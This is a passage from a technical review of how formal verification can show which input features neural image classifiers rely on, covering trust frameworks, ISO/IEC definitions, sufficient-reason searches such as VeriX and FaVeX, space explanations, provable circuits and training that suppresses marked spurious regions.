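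### Trust from reliability and trust from reasons

How much these gaps matter depends partly on what people need before they can trust a system. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue for *computational reliabilism*, the view that a physician is justified in believing an algorithm's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow how the process works.

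They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- *Verification and validation* compare results with known solutions and with experiments.
- *Robustness analysis* checks whether a result reflects the core of a model or is an artefact of it.
- A track record shows where earlier systems succeeded and failed.
- Experts judge the system and its results.

A robustness certificate doesn't quite match any of these, since "verification" here means comparing with known answers, not formal proof. But it is clearly the same general type of evidence.

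Durán and Jongsma are sceptical of explanations. A program that explains a black box may be a black box itself, in which case the physician needs a reason to trust the explanation. ProFIt avoids part of this problem, because the verifier proves that the neurons it selects are sufficient. The step from a neuron to a pixel map has no such proof, and the researchers' reading of the map has even less support. Durán and Jongsma aren't entirely consistent about transparency, since they write that reliabilism doesn't require it but later describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

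Even on this account, reliability depends on the setting. They note that the cancer advice system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. A certificate based on one hospital's scans therefore needs further support before it counts as evidence at another, and knowing what the network relies on is one way to provide it.

They also hold that a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Two physicians may both fully believe the prediction and aim for safety, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

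In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trust relative to a *contract*, something specific that a person expects the system to do. *Extrinsic* trust comes from watching the system's behaviour and amounts to trust in the evaluation. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the system's reasoning. The person has to understand how the system really reaches its answers, and this has to match what the person considers good reasoning. One of their examples is the expectation that a system should not decide anything by counting the commas in a text. The expectation that an answer should not depend on the background is of the same type.

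A sound certificate is the strongest evidence an evaluation can give that a network's answer stays correct within a given ball, at least for the network as defined in exact arithmetic. It is only weak evidence that the network reads digits the way a person does, since a network can be certified without doing so.

Jacovi and colleagues also propose a test of whether trust is *warranted*. If it is, making the system worse should lower people's trust in it. Someone might trust the CROWN-IBP network to ignore the background because it has so many certificates. If a colleague secretly replaced it with the standard network, the number of certificates would fall only slightly, and this person's trust would hardly change. That trust was therefore largely unwarranted, even if the CROWN-IBP network does ignore the background.

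Pixel maps need to pass the same test. Some popular kinds failed it when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, which makes a network drastically worse. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which data scientists came to trust models without good grounds, although they understood some of the mathematics.

The two accounts differ on whether a person has to understand the reasoning. This difference matters less for the central study than it might seem. A reliabilist can ignore the maps as long as conditions stay the same, while someone who wants intrinsic trust needs better maps than the study provides.

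### What the standards cover

The British Standards Institution still lists the 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard as current. The standard describes three steps: model the system, state the requirement mathematically, and use a formal method to look for a proof or a counterexample, though the result may be inconclusive. It presents formal methods as a complement to other methods of building trust, including statistical tests.

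It covers more than robustness in the sense of a constant answer. *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and *sensitivity* is the extent to which it varies. A good classifier needs both, stability under noise and sensitivity to changes that alter the correct answer. (The note on sensitivity in the standard states that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to react to informative changes, which contradicts the definition and looks like a mistake.)

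A third term, *relevance*, comes closest to the question about background pixels. The standard defines it as the importance of an input's impact on the output, relative to all other inputs. The standard has a property and a criterion for relevance, and its guidance on design and development includes a section on identifying the features that a network recognises. An international standard on formal methods therefore already includes the idea that an assessment should consider what a network responds to, as well as whether its answer stays the same.

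The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI put resilience to attack under technical robustness and safety, and technical explainability under a separate requirement, transparency. Jacovi and colleagues match each of the guidelines' requirements with suitable methods. They list adversarial attacks and defences for resilience to attack, and saliency maps for technical explainability. On that scheme, a robustness certificate would be evidence for the first requirement and a map of its proof features would be evidence for the second.

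## Guarantees that name the input features they use

A robustness certificate doesn't show which pixels matter, and the pixel maps drawn from it aren't themselves proven. Some methods include the features in the statement that the verifier proves. Others prove which neurons the network's output depends on, or train the network to ignore features that a person has marked.

### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* for a network's answer is a set of input features that guarantees it. As long as these features keep their values, the class stays the same however the other features vary within a stated range. The reason is *minimal* if dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. (ProFIt's sufficient sets are similar, but they consist of neurons in the last hidden layer, and ProFIt deletes the other neurons instead of letting them vary.)

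A verifier can check a proposed reason with one query. The query is an ordinary robustness property in which the fixed features have radius 0 and the free ones have radius ε. To find a minimal reason, a program frees the features one at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature, together with those that are already free, and run the verifier.
3. If the verifier proves that the class can't change, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again for good.
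4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

One pass over the features is enough because freeing more of them only enlarges the region, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on would still have to stay fixed later.

For example, suppose the margin is 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5, the image is (1, 1, 1), and free inputs can take any value in [0, 1]. The table gives the lowest margin at each step for two orders.

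| Order | First feature free | Second feature too | Third feature too | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.5, stays free | −0.5, fixed again | −0.5, fixed again | {x₂, x₃} |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2.5, stays free | 1.5, stays free | −1.5, fixed again | {x₁} |

Both reasons are minimal. Suppose that x₁ is a watermark and that x₂ and x₃ are the object. Someone who used the first order would think that the network relies on the object, while someone who used the second would think that it relies on the watermark. Both proofs are correct, so neither settles which one the network uses. There may be no single answer, because the margin adds up evidence from both.

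The two proofs have different practical consequences. Because {x₁} is sufficient, an image with the watermark but no object still gets this class, with a margin of 1.5. Removing the watermark from this image won't change the answer, since {x₂, x₃} is also sufficient. Someone who saw only the second proof could easily miss the false alarms that the first one implies.

Listing every minimal reason would avoid this, but the number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features (Durand, 2025, *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*). It is usually easier to test a chosen feature directly. To find out whether the watermark alone can force the class, one can fix x₁, let the other features vary, and run the verifier once. Someone has to specify which pixels are the watermark, but no search is necessary.

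The sufficient reason depends on the range as well as the order. If each input may change by at most 0.7, all three can vary at once without making the margin negative, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. At 0.8, any one of the three inputs is a sufficient reason on its own. An ordinary robustness certificate proves that the empty set is sufficient, so the empty set is the minimal sufficient reason for every image that Banerjee and colleagues certified, at the certified radius. Only a larger radius can reveal anything about individual pixels.

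### VeriX

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used this procedure on image classifiers, with Marabou as the verifier. They measured how much the network's confidence changed when they deleted or inverted each pixel, then freed the least influential pixels first. On MNIST, with ε = 0.05, this order left an average of 180.6 of the 784 pixels fixed, compared with 294.2 for a random order. Each image took about three minutes. On traffic signs, with ε = 0.005, the averages were 357.0 fixed pixels and 14 minutes per image.

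The guarantee requires only a sound verifier, but ensuring that the reason is minimal also requires a complete one, because an "unknown" result leaves a pixel fixed that might have been free. When Wu and colleagues switched to an incomplete verifier, the average reason on MNIST grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels.

Their MNIST reasons contain many background pixels. For a handwritten 2, the fixed pixels include blank ones on the left and in the middle, where ink could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. Similarly, the sufficient reasons for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway include places where the centreline could have been but wasn't. The central study defines spurious features by location, so the blank pixels around the 2 would count as spurious. With VeriX, a person can judge these pixels one by one, because a complete verifier supplies a counterexample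 for every fixed pixel. If changing a blank pixel, along with the free ones, produces the answer 8, that pixel helps to rule out an 8.

Like the pixel maps, VeriX covers only changes of up to ε, so larger changes to a free pixel may still change the network's answer. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a heuristic that selects whole segments of an image without a proof. They pasted the selected segments onto up to 1,000 other images, and only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations from Anchors kept the answer unchanged. They didn't run this test on VeriX's pixels, and its guarantee doesn't imply that those pixels would pass.

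### Faster searches and larger networks

The search takes one verifier call per pixel, so most later work aims to reduce the number of calls. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which frees pixels in batches and halves a batch when the proof fails. It also ranks each pixel by a proven bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies. Together with a better order for checking rival classes, these changes cut the average time for a small convolutional MNIST network from 439 to 42 seconds. For a similar traffic-sign network, they reduced the average size of a reason from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels.

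*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) searches for sufficient reasons in a smaller, abstract network that allows for everything the original can do. A sufficient reason for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original, though it may contain more pixels than the original needs.

On large networks, the main obstacle is the verifier's time limit. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a seven-layer MNIST network with certified training and about 230,000 ReLUs. With the usual definition and 60 seconds per query, the search took four hours per image at ε = 0.25. It left 452 pixels fixed and found no counterexamples, so it couldn't establish which of those pixels mattered.

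The FaVeX method labels a pixel "unknown" if the verifier runs out of time. Later queries let the unknown pixels vary too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. FaVeX took 74 minutes per image on the same network. On average, it found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 unknown. The class is guaranteed if all 457 stay fixed, but those pixels make up 58% of the image, far too many for a useful explanation. The 207 are more informative, and in one example they trace a plausible change from one digit to another. But a counterexample for one of them may also need changes to the unknown pixels, so it is weaker evidence about that pixel than a counterexample from VeriX. These averages come from only three images.

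The radius of 0.25 is larger than the network's training radius of 0.2, which makes sense because most of the reasons would probably be empty at 0.2.

#### Sizes by training method

Two studies compare sufficient reasons for networks trained in different ways. Wu and colleagues used a small fully connected network and a complete verifier, while Durand used a convolutional network and CROWN, an incomplete verifier. The certified network in the table was trained with CC-IBP, which is related to MTL-IBP and is the method CC-Dist builds on.

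| Data | ε | Training | Average number of fixed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | standard | 177 of 784 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | adversarial | 128 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | standard | 984 of 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | certified | 746 of 1,024 |

Robust training gives smaller reasons in both studies. The MNIST figures understate the difference because they leave out images whose reason is empty. These were 4% of the images for the standard network and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one. Counting each empty reason as 0 pixels gives averages of about 170 and 61 pixels.

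The CIFAR-10 difference is harder to interpret. CROWN proves much more about networks with certified training, so their reasons would be smaller even if both networks needed the same number of pixels. An incomplete verifier can make reasons much larger. On one small MNIST network, with the pixels in the same order, Durand had to keep 165 pixels fixed with a complete verifier and 322 with α-CROWN.

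Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely on the few pixels that matter. That may be true, but a network that responds less to every pixel would also need fewer fixed pixels, whether it relied on the object or the background. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the fixed pixels that lie on the background. De Palma and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of training methods to future work.

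The size of a reason may still be useful as a warning. For the standard MNIST network, misclassified images had an average of 399 fixed pixels, compared with 177 for correctly classified ones. Wu and colleagues also gave traffic signs to a digit classifier. In a randomly chosen pair of one sign and one digit, the sign has the larger reason about 98% of the time. This is an easy test, though, because traffic signs differ from digits much more than one hospital's scans differ from another's.

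### Regions instead of fixed pixels

A sufficient reason fixes some features at exact values, which is more than the guarantee usually needs. A *space explanation* is a formula about the inputs such that every input satisfying it gets the same class. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, illustrate it with a small network whose three inputs lie in [0, 4]. Its two hidden neurons are

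h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

and the network chooses the first class if h₁ ≥ 4h₂. At the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the first class wins. Three kinds of statement guarantee that answer:

- Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 covers a line in the input space.
- Allowing x₁ to be anywhere in [1, 4] and x₃ anywhere in [3, 4] covers 3/16 of the space.
- The formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 covers half of it. Since x₂ is at most 4, the formula forces h₂ to be 0.

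The tool SpEXplAIn derives such formulas from a proof. A logic solver first proves that the statement "the input equals the given image" contradicts the statement "the network assigns a different class". A procedure called *Craig interpolation* then extracts a formula that follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and contains only input variables. Every input that satisfies this formula must therefore get the original class.

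In the watermark example, the formula 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5 is a space explanation that includes both sufficient reasons and shows that the watermark has three times the weight of each object pixel. But the formula is short only because the network is so simple. For a real classifier, an exact formula could be as hard to read as the network, and Kolárik and colleagues accept that formulas need to be interpretable as well as cover many inputs. Scale also limits SpEXplAIn, because it relies on a general logic solver. According to De Palma and colleagues, verifiers built on such solvers scale much worse than modern branch and bound.

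### Provable circuits and compact proofs

Hadad and colleagues prove statements about neurons instead of pixels. A *circuit* is a part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by setting the rest of the network to constant values and comparing outputs on sample images. Hadad and colleagues require the scores of the circuit and the full network to differ by at most δ on every input in a ball. To prove this, they combine the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier then bounds the difference between their outputs.

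This requirement is stricter than ProFIt's, under which the pruned network only has to keep its answer. In the earlier example, a single neuron was sufficient even though another counted against the class. Pruning could change the margin there by up to 2, so the sufficient neuron would fail as a circuit for any small δ.

The constants are a weak point, because the removed neurons might never take those values in practice. A second guarantee therefore covers every combination of values that these neurons take on some input in a stated region. For each combination, the circuit's output on the sample images must stay within δ of the network's.

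Finding a small circuit is harder than finding a small sufficient reason, because keeping an extra neuron can break a guarantee, while fixing an extra input never does. If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not, so a search that removes one neuron at a time would keep both. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of minimality. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain at least one part whose removal breaks it, and a halving search like ProFIt's ensures no more than this. The strongest requires that no smaller circuit work at all. The number of checks in a halving search grows with the logarithm of the network's size, whereas removing single parts until no more can be removed may take a number of checks that grows with the square of its size.

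They ran these searches with α,β-CROWN on image classifiers common in verification research, and found that tiny input changes could break circuits chosen by sampling. Each check covers two copies of the network, so the method works only when the verifier can handle both together. A person still has to choose δ and work out what the neurons in the circuit respond to.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) started from an understanding of the network and used it to write the proof. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is very long. Knowing how the weights solve the task allows a much shorter proof, though often with a looser bound. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs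 seemed to require more understanding, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

These proofs are more like program proofs with readable invariants than ProFIt's proofs are. They also test the researcher's understanding of the mechanism, because a wrong understanding leads to a poor bound. However, somebody has to understand the network first, and the small errors left by an imperfect explanation add up. No comparable proofs exist for the image classifiers in the central study.

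### Training with marked regions

All of these methods examine a finished network. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, instead change the training so that the network learns to ignore certain regions. For each training image, a person or a program marks the pixels that should be irrelevant. IBP then passes a box through the network in which only the marked pixels vary, by up to κ, and training minimises

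standard loss + α · IBP loss over this box,

where α sets the weight of the second term. Ordinary certified training weakens every pixel's influence, including that of faint strokes. Here the penalty applies only to the marked pixels, so κ can be large enough to suppress a strong background cue without erasing the object. If training removes all of the watermark's weight in the earlier example, no minimal sufficient reason can contain it, whatever the order of the search.

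An older method penalises the gradient at the marked pixels. But larger changes to those pixels can still alter the answer even when the gradient is zero, as Heo and colleagues show on a two-dimensional dataset. The network trained with the gradient penalty ignored the forbidden coordinate close to each training point but not between them, unless they also smoothed the whole network heavily. The network trained with IBP ignored that coordinate nearly everywhere.

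They then tested the methods on images:

- In Decoy-MNIST, each image combines a digit with a coloured decoy. The decoy gives away the class during training but points to a wrong class in the test.
- In a set of leaf photographs, networks learn to detect disease partly from the nutrient solution behind the leaf. The test images have a uniform background.
- In ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs, half of the benign lesions have a colourful patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones do.

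The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the percentage of test images the network classifies correctly in the group where it does worst. Each class is one group, except that benign lesions form two groups, those with a patch and those without.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD on marked pixels | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
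| IBP on marked pixels | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Marking regions clearly helps, but proven bounds do no better than attacks in this comparison. Neither works well alone on Decoy-MNIST, where every pixel in the irrelevant half of the image reveals the class. The gradient penalty and the IBP loss seem to fail differently there. The penalty also weakened the network's response to the digit, while IBP left some response to the decoy.

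On skin lesions, training with IBP on the marked patches raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 68.4%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 67.7%. Worst-group accuracy does not show that the network missed more cancers. A hospital might well prefer the standard network, even though it relies on the patch.

Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for networks with fewer than about four layers. For a larger network, a ResNet-18, they used PGD on about 600 photographs from six ImageNet classes. A score for how strongly the network responds to the object relative to the background rose from 47.9 to 58.7 with PGD alone and to 65.0 with the gradient penalty added. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.8% with PGD alone and to 94.6% with the penalty.

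They report accuracies, not certificates. To prove that the answer on a new image doesn't depend on the background, someone would have to mark the background in that image too and run a verifier on it. Marking is laborious, although a program can do it when the same patch or tag keeps appearing. Neuron activation maps helped produce the masks for 52,521 images in Salient ImageNet, the source of the 600 photographs. Masks can also be incomplete. The skin lesion masks cover only the patch, so training doesn't penalise reliance on any other misleading cue.

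Durand's method doesn't require human marking. It applies certified training only to the pixels with the smallest gradients early in training, which is meant to produce sufficient reasons that are small but not empty. But if the network has already learned to rely on a watermark, the watermark's gradient will be large, and the method won't apply certified training to it.

Marking every blank pixel in MNIST images would be a mistake, even though a program could do it easily, because the marked region of a 3 would include the gaps on its left side. Training with a large κ would then teach the network to classify the digit as a 3 even when ink fills those gaps and turns it into an 8.
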